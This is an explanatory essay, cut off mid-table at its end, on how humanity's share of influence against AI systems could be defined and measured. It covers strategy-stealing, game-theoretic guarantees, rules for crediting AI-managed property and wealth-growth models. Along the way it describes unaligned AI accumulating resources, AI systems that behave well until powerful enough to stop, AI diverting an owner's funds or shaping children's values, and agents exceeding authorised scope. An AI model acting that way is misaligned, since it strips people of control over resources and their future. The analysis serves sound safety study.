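# What counts as humanity's share of influence and how it could be measured

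## Where the idea of a human share comes from

Humanity's share of influence is the fraction of some measured quantity, such as wealth, energy or votes, that people hold. Writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) treat it as a sign of how much say people have over the future. Some fear that AI systems will acquire most of the world's resources and use them for ends that no person chose. A modest goal in response is for people to keep the share they have now. That goal means little until someone specifies whose holdings count as human, what unit to measure them in, what total to compare them with, and what date to use as the baseline.

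The fear is about unaligned AI, which pursues goals that the people it serves do not share. The standard example is a system whose only goal is to make paperclips. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) calls an AI system aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. A system that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it bought them because it believed the person likes apples. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said he expects AI systems to help people build things and, more broadly, to do whatever people now do for each other. Because alignment concerns motive, not ability, an aligned system can still be a poor investor or a naive negotiator, and its owner can lose influence through its mistakes.

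### Christiano's argument

The following year, in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) considered a world that contains both kinds of system. If unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%, he wrote, people might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources end up serving things people like. His argument relies on symmetry. People could be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gathers influence as effectively as the AI does, none of the hundred parties has an advantage, so each can expect 1% of the outcome and people together can expect 99%.

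The figure is an average over possible outcomes, so a winner-take-all lottery in which the AI has a 1% chance of winning meets it as well as a peaceful division does.

An unaligned AI may seem to have an advantage over people because it knows what it wants and can commit its resources to that goal at once, whereas people have not settled what they want in the long run. Christiano answers that people should aim for flexible influence, which serves many different goals, so they can decide later how to use it. A plant that can only bend wire into paperclips gives its owner very little flexible influence, while money or a general-purpose computer gives a good deal. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that wins them a similar amount of flexible influence.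 The name comes from a proof technique in the theory of two-player games, in which one player borrows the other's supposed winning strategy. Christiano keeps little of the technique apart from the appeal to symmetry.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* uses a financial comparison to show why being able to copy a rival's strategy matters. An investor with $100 mistakenly hands $50 to a rival firm, which triples its money every year while she only doubles hers. She gets richer every year, but her share of their combined wealth falls from half to about 12% after five years and below 2% after ten. In a second example, a hedge fund with a million dollars loses $100,000 to a competitor but can copy the competitor's strategy. It splits the remaining money into nine funds of $100,000 and has each run that strategy. All ten funds have the same expected return, so the original owner's expected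 share stays at 90%. Similarly, if people lose a tenth of their power to an AI system, copying its strategy does not win the tenth back, but it stops the loss from growing. On this view, an AI that only turns its tenth into paperclips is no further threat, because making paperclips does not add to its power.

Christiano thought the assumption was a good enough approximation, though not really true, and most of his post lists eleven ways it could fail. One is failure to solve the alignment problem, because unaligned systems would then be better at thinking than anything working for people, and people could not copy that advantage. Another is that an unaligned AI could threaten to kill people, who may be unable to make an equivalent threat against something less fragile than they are. A list that long makes it less clear that the approximation is good enough. The list is still useful for measurement,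 because each entry describes a way in which a person and an AI with equal resources could end up with unequal influence.

In the comments under the post, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked whether "assumption" was the right word, since Christiano seemed to be recommending work that would make it true. Christiano replied that he meant something to assume for the sake of argument. For instance, one might defend a design for an aligned AI by showing that it leads to an acceptable outcome if strategy-stealing holds. Wei Dai pointed out that this argument needs another step, because the assumption says only that people get a similar amount of flexible influence, and an acceptable outcome also requires that this be enough to get them what they value. Whether it is enough depends on their values. If an AI takes 1% of the universe, someone who would be content with one well-run galaxy loses almost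 nothing, but someone who cannot bear what the AI does with its 1% may lose a great deal.

### The game theory behind it

Christiano credits the argument to Jessica Taylor, who had proved a version of it for what she called unit-sum games. In these games, *n* players each choose an action, and their actions and an unknown fact *x* about the world determine each player's portion of one unit of reward. Player *i* receives *s*ᵢ(*x*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ). Portions are never negative and always add up to 1. The game is symmetric if the players' identities make no difference, so that players who trade actions also trade portions. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together. In Christiano's case, the unit is the long-run future, and each of a hundred players represents 1% of present resources.

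Symmetry does not by itself make a coalition's reward proportional to its size, as an example from Taylor shows. Every player names a whole number from 1 to *k*, and the players who named the most popular number split a reward of 1 evenly. A coalition with more than half of the players can guarantee that its number wins by picking one at random and having all its members name it. An outsider guesses that number with probability 1/*k* and then receives at most 2/*n*, where *n* is the number of players. There are at most *n*/2 outsiders, so their expected total is at most 1/*k*. If *k* is 1,000 and 51 of 100 players form a coalition, the other 49 together can expect at most 0.1% of the reward. People who hold 49% of the world's resources therefore have no general guarantee of anything close to 49%.

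Large coalitions do have a guarantee. Taylor proved that if a coalition contains at least (*k*−1)/*k* of the players in a symmetric unit-sum game, for some whole number *k* greater than 1, then it can respond to the other players' policies with a policy that secures at least (*k*−1)/*k* of the unit in expectation, whatever *x* turns out to be. The proof uses Christiano's division into groups. It treats everyone outside the coalition as a single opposing group of *m* players. Since *m* is at most *n*/*k*, the coalition has room for *k*−1 separate groups of *m*. Each group draws its actions, independently of the rest, from the same probability distribution that the opponents use. All *k* groups are then the same size and behave in the same way, so by symmetry they expect equal portions. These portions cannot add up to more than 1, so the opponents expect at most 1/*k* and the coalition expects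 the rest.

Two features of the proof matter outside mathematics. First, the coalition does not need to know *x*, because if the opponents have stumbled on a plan that suits the world as it is, the copies have the same plan. Second, the coalition does not need unusual discipline, because its members coordinate only within groups the size of the opposing one. This is fortunate because a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

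A closely related result holds for zero-sum games, where gains and losses cancel and an equal share is zero. According to *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (2024), a lone player facing all the others as a coalition in a symmetric zero-sum game can guarantee itself at most zero. This holds even if the coalition's members randomise separately. If they coordinate their random choices, the lone player's guarantee stays the same or falls.

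Taylor's guarantee rises in steps. A coalition of 99 players in 100 can secure 99% and a coalition of 90 can secure 90%, but a coalition of 66, just short of two thirds, can be sure of only half. A small game shows that these steps are not an artefact of the proof and that no cleverer strategy would guarantee the 66 players 66%.

Five players each choose red or blue. Those who chose the more common colour pay 1 each, and those who chose the rarer colour split the proceeds. The game is symmetric. Two players form a coalition, and one chooses red and the other blue. The other three form a majority coalition and may even look at the pair's choices before making their own. If all three choose blue, the pair's red player collects all 4 and its blue player pays 1, so the pair gains 3 and the majority loses 3. If two of the three choose blue and one chooses red, the three blue players pay 1 each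 and the two red players get 1.5 each, so the pair gains 0.5 and the majority loses 0.5. The remaining cases are the same with the colours swapped, so the majority loses whatever it chooses.

Two members of the majority can match the minority pair exactly, but the third has no partner, and everyone else gains from its losses. Adding 1 to every player's result and dividing by 5 gives a unit-sum game in which the majority has 60% of the players but can get no more than 50% of the reward. Taylor's theorem already guarantees a coalition of that size at least 50%, so no higher general guarantee is possible for that size. In larger versions of the game, coalitions with just under two thirds of the players are also limited to half the reward. The problem disappears when the split is 99% to 1%, but the theorem cannot be used to argue that humans who start with a 60 or 65% share would keep it.

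### When equal holdings give equal prospects

The proof works because the players are interchangeable. The world's resources are not already divided into identical players, so anyone who applies the theorem has to divide them into pieces and treat each piece as a player. This is valid only if the unit used to measure the pieces meets a symmetry condition, meaning that equal amounts of it give their holders equal prospects of influence. If $1 billion reliably produces more future influence in an AI system's hands than in human hands, then people with 99% of the dollars do not have 99 players to the AI's one, and the theorem does not apply to their dollars.

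Taylor recognized part of this difficulty. How a sensible agent gains resources depends on its circumstances, so a plan for exploiting one mine doesn't help the owner of another. She suggested treating an "action" as a method for turning an agent's circumstances into a plan, but left open how an agent would copy a rival's method.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* describes other obstacles to copying. A rival may keep its methods secret, or people may understand a method but be unable to carry it out, as with the enormous search through possible moves that the Go-playing program AlphaGo performs. Choosing a better unit is unlikely to remove these obstacles, because a more capable planner gets more out of a joule as well as a dollar. Another objection in the essay applies to any common unit. An AI system's power might grow if every human died, but humanity's would not. The essay suggests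 copying the thinking that produced such a plan instead of the plan itself. This may not help, since the same thinking applied on people's behalf may find that they have no equally good move. Even equally able parties can end up with unequal influence if one consumes what the other saves.

The condition can also fail when an AI system serves some human goals better than others. *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020) proposes a formal test for this. The test ranks all the actions open to the system by how well they serve a given goal, then finds the fraction *q* such that picking at random from the best *q* of them does as well as the system does. The system's optimization power for that goal is −log₂ *q*, so a system that does as well as a random pick from the best 1 in 1,024 actions scores 10 bits. The system is compatible with strategy-stealing if its scores have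 a small standard deviation across the goals people might give it.

The essay's example is an AI aligned with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. It does what he asks, but it is much better at making money for Google than at leaving the world in a good state. He might give it wide powers to make money, or because competition forces him to, and his other aims would lose out in the long run. This could happen without any unaligned AI gaining anything. A count that credits all of Pichai's holdings to a human would show no change, even though the influence has become much less flexible.

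### The ratio and its four choices

Every version of the human share has the same arithmetic form:

share of influence = human holdings ÷ total counted

People have kept their share if the ratio at some later date is at least as high as at the start. In his example, Christiano assumes a ratio of 99 to 100. Calculating the actual ratio requires four choices.

The holder of a resource is the person, institution or AI system credited with it. A rule about holders determines which resources count in the numerator of the human share, including in hard cases such as a company that people own and AI systems run.

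The unit is what influence is measured in, such as dollars, joules or votes. The numerator and denominator of the share have to be in the same unit.

The denominator, or the total against which the share is measured, may include only what somebody already owns, or also resources that nobody has claimed, such as distant stars.

Humanity's share at the baseline date is the standard for judging its later shares. Christiano's example begins after an unaligned AI has acquired its 1%, whereas the hedge-fund comparison comes from a scenario in which humanity starts with everything.

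## Whose holdings count as human

Christiano's example starts with resources already divided into a human 99% and an AI 1%. Dividing real resources requires a rule for deciding who holds each one, and there are three candidates. Under legal title, the holder is the resource's legal owner. Under benefit, it is whoever's purposes the resource serves. Under effective control, it is whoever can actually decide what happens to the resource, whether or not they own it.

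Once AI systems manage property, humanity's total can depend on whether a resource is credited to its owner, its beneficiary or whoever makes decisions about it. When all three were people, that choice could affect only which person was credited.

### One fund under three rules

Suppose a woman owns an investment fund worth $100 and lets an AI system run it entirely. The AI picks the investments, signs the contracts and moves the money.

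By legal title, all $100 is human until she sells the fund or gives it away, whatever the AI does in the meantime.

If we classify holdings by who benefits from them, all $100 counts as human when the AI invests on her behalf and she eventually spends the proceeds. If $30 will go on computing time for a project of the AI's own, only $70 does. This is hard to audit, because a bill for computing time looks the same whether the AI was researching shares or pursuing its own project. An auditor may also be unable to tell whether an AI that reinvests every dollar for thirty years is investing patiently for her or never intends to pay her.

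Who effectively controls the fund depends on what would happen if she disagreed with the AI. She controls it if she can withdraw the money or replace the AI, even if she never does either. But if the AI has the only passwords and could refuse her, it controls the fund, even if it has done nothing she would object to.

| What the AI does, and what the owner can do | Human part by legal title | Human part by benefit | Human part by effective control |
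|---|---|---|---|
| Serves her, and she can withdraw the money | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Serves her, but she could not withdraw the money | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Diverts $30, but she could stop it | $100 | $70 | $100 |
| Diverts $30, and she could not stop it | $100 | $70 | $0 |

An owner who benefits from an AI she doesn't control depends on it continuing to serve her, while an owner who has control but is losing $30 can stop the losses once she notices them. If she cannot follow the AI's trades, she may never notice, so it is unclear how much control an off switch gives her. Formal definitions of control are meant to settle such cases.

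Of these rules, effective control comes closest to capturing people's say over the future, but it is much harder to observe than title, which people record in contracts and public registers. OpenAI's August 2026 report describes an incident in July in which title and effective control were separated. The company's AI agents acted outside the scope it had authorised, on computing power it had the legal right to use.

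### Why legal title can give 100% by definition

If the law lets only people and their organisations own things, every owned resource can be traced back to people. For example, a company owns a data centre, a pension fund owns shares in the company, and retired workers have claims on the pension fund. All owned assets then count as human holdings, so the human share is 100%.

Measured by legal title, humanity's share would stay at 100% almost whatever happened. If an AI system steals $1 million, the victim is still the lawful owner, because a thief does not acquire title. The share would be the same the day after AI systems seized every factory on Earth as the day before. Including unowned resources in the total would lower humanity's share, but AI systems' share would still be zero.

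Current US law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons, meaning entities that can have rights and duties of their own, according to *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers. The law professor Liebman points out in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) that legal persons already include corporations, ships and municipalities. A legislature could therefore add AI systems, and perhaps a court could too.

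Several states have moved to prevent this. Idaho passed a law in 2022 under which AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI. AI Frontiers counts four such bans, adding North Dakota's 2023 law and Tennessee's 2026 law, but the wording of those two is weaker. Liebman notes that North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition from their bill before passing it, leaving only a general definition of "person". Tennessee's law is also a definition, but it mentions AI. According to the summary in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), "person" in the state's code does not include artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, computer hardware or any type of machine.

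More states may follow. AI Frontiers found that legislators had introduced bills of this kind in twelve states since 2022. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026), and a Kentucky legislator has proposed another (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026). But the Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals' legal rights, has challenged Utah's law in court, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The case was still pending in June 2026.

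AI systems had no rights to lose, so the main effect of these laws is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood later. They would help keep the human share at 100% when measured by legal title, but they do much less to preserve human control. AI Frontiers observes that they do not address whether agents that are not legal persons can run a corporation, which is a legal person. Idaho's statute, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, expressly preserves the legal status of corporations that the state recognised before July 2022. An AI system in Idaho can't own a warehouse, but the statute doesn't stop it from making every decision for a company that owns one.

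### Proposals to let AI systems hold property

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, have argued, however, that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could be useful because it would help hold them accountable. Courts can fine an agent that has money and can bar it from buying computing power, so an AI system with goals of its own would have something to lose by breaking the law. This does not require the system to be conscious, any more than fining a corporation does.

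If AI systems could own things directly, legal title would at least become informative about the human share. An AI system that earned and kept $10 in a world worth $100 would reduce that share to 90%, and anyone could see the change in ownership registers.

A more recent proposal would let AI systems control property without owning it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Identifiable people would have to own it, and AI systems would run it. When someone creates an A-corp, an AI manager would receive a cryptographic key, a secret code that proves its authority. The key would let it spend the company's assets, bind the company to contracts and settle its lawsuits. The manager could also issue weaker credentials to other AI systems, such as one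 that allows purchases of up to $100. The proposal calls the AI manager's permissions "owner" permissions, although the legal owner is a person.

Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, whose members govern them through software instead of a conventional board. Tennessee law allows an algorithm to govern such an organisation, which is a legal person, even though the algorithm itself cannot be one.

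The A-corp is the $100 fund turned into a legal form. An economy made up entirely of A-corps would be 100% human by title but might be almost entirely AI by effective control, depending on how easily owners could step in. Arbel and colleagues expect badly organised A-corps to squander their resources and die out, leaving companies whose goals generally match those of their senior AI managers. They acknowledge that those goals may differ from the owner's. An owner who noticed might take out all the money and close the company. If the company was doing well, though, she might prefer to let the AI spend some of the company's assets on its own goals, as a kind of salary. Those assets would still be hers by title but would no longer count as human by benefit.

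The obvious objection is that AI systems would end up with most of the economy in practice, even if not on paper. Arbel and colleagues reply that the returns from automating human work have to go somewhere, and that without A-corps there is a good chance they would go to the few companies that develop and own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the proceeds. These taxes might do less economic damage than taxes on people, because people may respond by working less, while an AI system may not value leisure. People would also keep the vote, so they could ban AI systems from critical sectors or limit an A-corp's size until it had a record of trustworthy conduct.

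This reply does more to protect people's incomes than their control. A large enough tax could keep everyone comfortable while AI systems made nearly every decision about what to build. The reply also assumes that people will keep control of governments while losing control of much of the economy. If economic control brings political influence, the taxes and limits may be hard to pass when people need them. AI Frontiers warns of the same danger from giving AI legal rights in general, but adds that a powerful enough system might accumulate wealth without any legal status.

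### Money in an aligned AI's account

If the law let AI systems have bank accounts, and one of them used its account only to do what people want, Christiano would count that money on the human side. The AI would have both title to the money and control of it, so he is in effect counting by who benefits. This suits his argument, because people compete with unaligned AI partly through AI systems that work for them.

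Nobody can calculate the human share under Christiano's rule without knowing which AI systems are aligned. If AI systems hold $60 of the world's $100, the human share is 100% if all of them are aligned and 40% if none are. Researchers also worry about systems that behave well only until they are powerful enough to stop. A count based on behaviour would credit these systems' money to people, and the measured human share would fall sharply when they stopped behaving well, even though no money had changed hands. Counting by effective control would have given the lower figure all along. That is a strong reason for anyone who wants a warning to use it alongside Christiano's rule, even though it counts an aligned AI's savings as a loss to humans.

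### Companies and states

People worried about owners losing control of their property long before AI. The classic account is *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means. They argued that shareholders in many large American companies had title to the company and a claim on its profits but had lost effective control, because there were too many of them for any one to direct the managers. The managers often owned very little of the company themselves. By their count, managers controlled 44% of the 200 largest companies outside banking, and these companies had 58% of the group's combined wealth.

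The managers were people, so the control that shareholders lost went to other humans, and humanity's total was 100% by either rule. When AI systems replace the managers, the control that shareholders lose leaves the human total. The threat of punishment, one of the older remedies, may also weaken. It works on companies because the people inside them fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders, and an AI manager may fear none of these.

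It is less clear how to count an institution that does things hardly any of its members want. A company may cut spending on safety because its rivals have, though its owners, managers and workers all wish it hadn't. A state may fight a war that most of its citizens oppose, though effective control is still human if some group of officials could end the war. If nobody could change an institution's course, nobody controls it, and it seems odd to credit its resources to humanity just because its members are human. But leaving those resources out would put the human share below 100% before AI systems held anything. Either treatment is defensible if it is used both at the baseline date and later. Crediting every company to humanity at the start and removing the unresponsive ones later would produce a measured loss that AI did not cause.

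Humanity's total also doesn't measure how people divide it. If one dictator controlled every resource on Earth, the human share would be 100%, the same as if eight billion people had equal parts. Arbel and colleagues offer the concentration of wealth in a few AI companies as the likely alternative to A-corps. That concentration would not lower the human share if people kept control of those companies.

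### Later generations and digital people

Everyone alive at the baseline date will eventually die, and their heirs may want very different things. The simplest rule is to count the holdings of whoever is human at each date, whatever they value. An alternative is to tie the count to the values people had at the baseline date, but then every change in values between generations counts as a loss of influence, and by that measure humanity has been losing its share throughout its history.

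The simple rule, however, misses AI influence over people's values. Suppose AI tutors raised a generation of children to want exactly what the AI systems wanted. The children would grow up to own everything, control everything and benefit from everything by their own standards. The human share would be 100% by all three rules, even though the AI systems would have got what they wanted. Detecting this would require information about how people acquired their values, which no register of holdings contains.

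Someone who accepts grandchildren with unfamiliar values needs a reason to object to an AI system with unfamiliar values. Counting only the influence held by humans excludes the AI system, but only by definition. If influence is counted by values instead, an AI system that shares the grandparents' values may be credited ahead of a grandchild who does not.

Digital copies of people would make it uncertain who counts as human. A digital copy would be a program detailed enough to carry on a particular person's memories and character, and nobody can make one yet. If such copies held $40 of the world's $100 and biological people held the rest, the human share would be 100% if the copies counted and 60% if they didn't. Tennessee's definition would probably exclude them, since it rules out software. Judging by who benefits would favor including them, at least at first, because a new copy has the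 same purposes as the original. Effective control of the $40 may lie with whoever runs the computer, rather than with the copies or their originals, because the operator could pause or alter the copies.

Copying also makes it harder to count holders. Arbel and colleagues point out that an AI agent can split into several copies that each inherit different parts of its memory, so it is unclear which, if any, is the original. How much this matters depends on whether influence is measured in wealth or votes. A woman with $100 who makes nine copies of herself has to divide the $100 among ten, so copying adds nothing to the human share of wealth. If each copy could vote, she and her copies would have ten votes instead of one. Giving AI systems the vote would raise the same problem on a larger scale because, as AI Frontiers warns, a single company could create very large numbers of them.

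## Market wealth as the measure

Once there is a rule for who holds what, the holdings must be measured in a common unit. Money is the obvious one, because most of what people own already has a price and economists estimate the world's total wealth.

### Adding up wealth

A holder's wealth is the total value of what they own at market prices, minus their debts. The human share is the wealth of all human holders divided by the wealth of all holders. A woman with a $300,000 house, $100,000 in shares and a $150,000 mortgage has $250,000 in wealth. The $150,000 she owes counts as wealth of the bank's owners, so the world total includes the value of the house only once.

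Subtracting debts prevents double counting, but it can hide how much an AI system controls. Suppose people own everything in a world worth $100 and lend $40 to an AI system, which spends it on chips. The system has $40 of chips and $40 of debt, so its wealth is zero and the human share is still 100%. But until the loan is due, the system controls 40% of the world's assets.

The Swiss bank UBS publishes one of the standard estimates of world wealth. Its *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026) covers 56 markets, which UBS estimates hold over 92% of the total. Personal wealth in these markets grew by 10.8% in 2025, measured in dollars. The United States held 35.7% of that wealth, an average of $696,277 per adult. The country has about 265 million adults, so these figures imply roughly $185 trillion for the United States, $520 trillion for the 56 markets and $560 trillion for the world.

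Personal wealth consists of financial assets and property such as housing, minus debts. It leaves out what governments own, such as roads and warships, and what nobody owns, such as the high seas and the stars. It also leaves out people's skills, since nobody can sell the right to all their future work.

Leaving skills out of the measure matters because AI could make them worthless. Suppose people have $99 of property and skills worth $200, and AI systems have $1. If automation wipes out the value of the skills, people lose two thirds of what they had, but their share of property stays at 99%. Even if the measure included skills, it would barely register the loss, because a share can stay almost constant when nobody else gains what people lose. In this example, people's share would fall only from 99.7% to 99%, since AI systems would still have just $1.

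### The case for counting in money

Someone with $1 million can buy land, chips, electricity or legal advice, and can wait ten years before deciding which. That makes money a good measure of flexible influence. Adding up different resources also requires a rule for how many chips equal a farm, and market prices already provide one.

Market wealth also reflects what buyers know. If an unaligned AI works out that a neglected metal will be vital in ten years and starts buying it, the price rises. The metal's owners become richer on paper before they know why, which gives them a reason to investigate before selling. A buyer that hides its purchases can avoid this for a while. Christiano describes a stronger protection in a comment under his post. An aligned AI would learn how to value resources from a still smarter AI, and so would know everything unaligned AIs know about which resources will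 help. If both sides bid with the same knowledge, a dollar should buy each side about the same amount of influence.

However, there are limits to converting wealth into other things. A market price is what the next buyer will pay for a small amount, so someone who tried to sell a tenth of the world's farmland at once would get much less per acre. This limit is greatest for humanity as a whole, which cannot convert its $560 trillion of assets because the only possible buyers are AI systems, and they so far own almost nothing. Wealth also mostly cannot buy votes or armies.

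### Growth and saving

Suppose AI systems hold a fraction *s* of all wealth, and their wealth grows by a factor *r* each year relative to human wealth. After *t* years their share is

*s* × *r*ᵗ ÷ (*s* × *r*ᵗ + 1 − *s*)

If *s* is 1% and *r* is 1.10, the AI share is 9% after 24 years, about 50% after 48 and 91% after 72. People's share falls by about 8 percentage points in the first 24 years and 40 in the next 24, so someone looking only at the early figures could underestimate the later loss. The timing is very sensitive to *r*. The AI share takes about 94 years to reach half if *r* is 1.05, and about 460 if it is 1.01.

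People need not become poorer while this happens. If human wealth grows by 5% a year, people will be about ten times as rich as they were at the start by the time their share falls to half of the total.

One side can outgrow the other by investing better or by spending less now. An unaligned AI might put everything it has into the long run, while people also spend on things like dinners and holidays. If the AI holds 1% of resources and people put only a tenth of their 99% into the long run, people contribute 9.9% of all resources and the AI contributes 1%. The AI then accounts for about 9% of long-run spending.

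Christiano replied that this may give unaligned AI a one-time advantage but leaves the rest of his argument intact. He suggested comparing only the resources each side devotes to the long run. If people's long-run funds grow as fast as the AI's, the AI's share stays at 9%. Wei Dai called this "too glib". He argued that if people would decide on reflection that they should care much more about the long run, a one-time loss could still deprive them of much of what the universe has to offer. Christiano agreed that he worried about people neglecting the distant future. He particularly worried that some would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time, which is worse than dropping out of the competition.

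His reply also requires people to leave the long-run tenth alone. Suppose instead that both sides earn 10% a year on everything they own, but the AI reinvests all its earnings while people reinvest a tenth of theirs and spend the rest. AI wealth then grows by 10% a year and human wealth by 1%. The AI's share of total wealth rises from 1% to half in about 54 years, and it keeps rising because the advantage recurs every year.

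People can disagree about whether this kind of decline is a loss. People spent the money on dinners and holidays, and nobody took it from them. Someone who wants humans to shape the distant future will mind, but someone who mainly wants people to live well may think the money was well spent.

### When prices change and holdings do not

Suppose people hold 100 plots of land and AI systems hold 100 chips, and each plot and each chip costs $1. Each side has half the wealth. If the price of chips halves, people have $100 out of $150, and their share rises from 50% to 67% even though nobody has bought or sold anything.

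Whether people have gained influence depends on why chips became cheaper. If a new design made the old chips obsolete, the AI systems' chips can do less than buyers expected, and 67% may be about right. But if factories learned to make the same chips at half the cost, the AI systems can do as much computing as before and can expand more cheaply. If they then use their earnings to buy another 100 chips, the human share returns to 50%, even though the AI systems have twice the computing power they began with.

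Valuing everything at the prices of the baseline date would remove the jump to 67%. After the AI systems bought their second hundred chips, the human share would be $100 out of $300, or 33%. However, fixed prices go out of date. A count at 1850 prices would value whale oil as a major source of light and have no price for a computer chip.

According to UBS, exchange rates are the main reason that economies' relative wealth changes from one year to the next. In 2025 the euro rose by almost 9% against the dollar, which helped to lift the share of world wealth in Europe, the Middle East and Africa from just under 25% to more than 26%. Asia-Pacific's share fell from almost 36% to 32.8%, even though its wealth grew by 5.9% in dollars. Similarly, if people and AI systems held different kinds of assets, a small yearly change in the human share of wealth could come entirely from changes in prices.

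### Who ends up with the capital

The growth examples take *r* as given. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell, a Stanford economist, and Patel, a podcast host, ask what would determine it in a fully automated economy. They start from economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow because rich people save more and earn higher returns.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital has needed workers to use it. For example, a third hammer adds little for someone with two hands. When rich people accumulate more capital, the return on each unit therefore falls and wages rise, which limits the gap between owners and workers. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States. Robots that could do every job would remove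 this limit, because a new robot would be useful even if there were few workers. Nearly all income would eventually go to the owners of robots and other capital.

Capital is already much more concentrated than income. Economists summarise concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For publicly traded shares, Trammell and Patel put it well above 0.9, since the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the shares and the poorer half own 1%.

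They suggest that full automation could raise the income figure to around 0.95. It would stay there if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction, earned the same return and suffered no shocks to their wealth. If some people continue to save more or earn higher returns, the gap keeps widening. Most of the world's wealth then ends up with those who started out rich, saved patiently, took the right amount of risk and found a way to commit themselves and their heirs to doing the same.

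The right amount of risk here is roughly what the Kelly rule prescribes, which maximises the expected logarithm of an investor's wealth. Consider a bet at even odds that wins 60% of the time. An investor who stakes everything each round multiplies their expected wealth by 1.2 per round, but has a 99.4% chance of losing everything within ten rounds. Under the Kelly rule, the investor stakes 20% of their wealth each round, which yields long-run growth of about 2% a round. Trammell and Patel report that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, the share of the world belonging to investors who roughly follow the rule almost certainly approaches 100% in the long run.

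This matters for how to state the human share, because Christiano's 99% is an average over possible outcomes. By that standard, an AI that stakes everything looks more dangerous than one that follows the Kelly rule, even though the AI that follows the Kelly rule ends up with more in nearly every outcome.

Trammell and Patel write about inequality among people and assume that people will own the capital. Their list of winning traits also fits AI systems uncomfortably well. An AI may have little it wants to consume, and Trammell and Patel note that committing an AI to a policy may be much easier than committing a person to one. An AI lacks the starting wealth, but the 48-year example shows how little it may need.

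The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made this objection in a comment under the essay. He expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero. An investor who owns a slice of every company keeps pace with the market, but rapid change creates new kinds of capital that no index fund holds yet, and Kulveit expects AI systems to know about them first. Trammell and Patel's own figures give this some support. The share of American corporate capital in private firms, which most small investors cannot buy into, has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

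Their partial answer is that everyone with a given budget will eventually be able to buy equally good AI investment advice. That would equalise returns if the advisers worked for their clients, but not if the best advisers were unaligned and kept the best opportunities for themselves.

The model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) includes the fraction of a country's capital that belongs to foreigners or to autonomous AI. The two cases are identical for the country's residents, because the income goes to someone else either way. If the fraction is 30%, residents receive 70% of the income from capital before tax. Growiec and colleagues take the fraction as given and assume that, without new policies, the concentration of ownership of each kind of asset stays constant. Trammell and Patel argue that differences in saving and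 returns would change that concentration.

Trammell and Patel's remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital. A tax could also hold the human share steady. If AI wealth grows each year by a factor of 1.10 relative to human wealth, a yearly tax of about 9% on AI wealth cancels the advantage, and a slightly lower rate is enough if people receive the proceeds. The tax would be hard to collect because owners can invest elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If she puts all her earnings into the other country, she will double her capital there in about a decade at a 5% return, but within a year at a 100% return. Every country would have to join in, and even then, the two think some capital might move to international waters or outer space.

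### Wealth at the moment of automation

Saving before full automation could matter even more, if wealth at that moment decides who gets the machines. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which AI replaces all human workers on the day it arrives. The total amount of labour stays the same, but households now receive AI labour according to their wealth:

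AI labour of a household = (its capital ÷ average capital)^λ ÷ the average of (capital ÷ average capital)^λ over all households

The parameter λ (lambda) sets how strongly a household's allocation depends on its wealth. At λ = 0 every household gets the same amount, as if the government had given each one a robot worker. At λ = 1 the allocation is proportional to wealth, so a household that is 10% richer than its neighbour gets 10% more. It gets 21% more at λ = 2 and 46% more at λ = 4. As λ grows without limit, the richest household gets nearly everything.

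Maresca's households are all human, but the same formula can include an AI system. Suppose an AI holds 1% of all capital and 9,900 people hold 0.01% each. At λ = 1, the AI receives 1% of the AI labour. At λ = 2, it receives just over half, because it is 100 times as rich as each person and so receives 10,000 times as much. If the people first pool their capital in 99 equal funds, and the formula treats each fund as one household, the AI's share falls back to 1%.

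So dollars meet the symmetry condition automatically only when λ is 1. At higher values, a large holder gets more per dollar than a small one, and people can keep their share only by forming groups as large as the AI, as they do in Christiano's argument. Nobody has measured λ. Maresca thinks it may be well above 1 because the richest have more market power, but he leaves open whether allocation would happen through markets or politics.

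In the model, λ has an observable effect on interest rates long before transformative AI arrives. Households compete to be rich when it does, so lenders want compensation for the capital they could have held instead and the claim on AI labour that would have come with it. Maresca calculated interest rates for two sets of beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive, one from the forecasts of the researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting site Metaculus, which put more weight on an early arrival.

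| λ | First-year interest rate, Cotra's forecast | First-year interest rate, Metaculus forecast |
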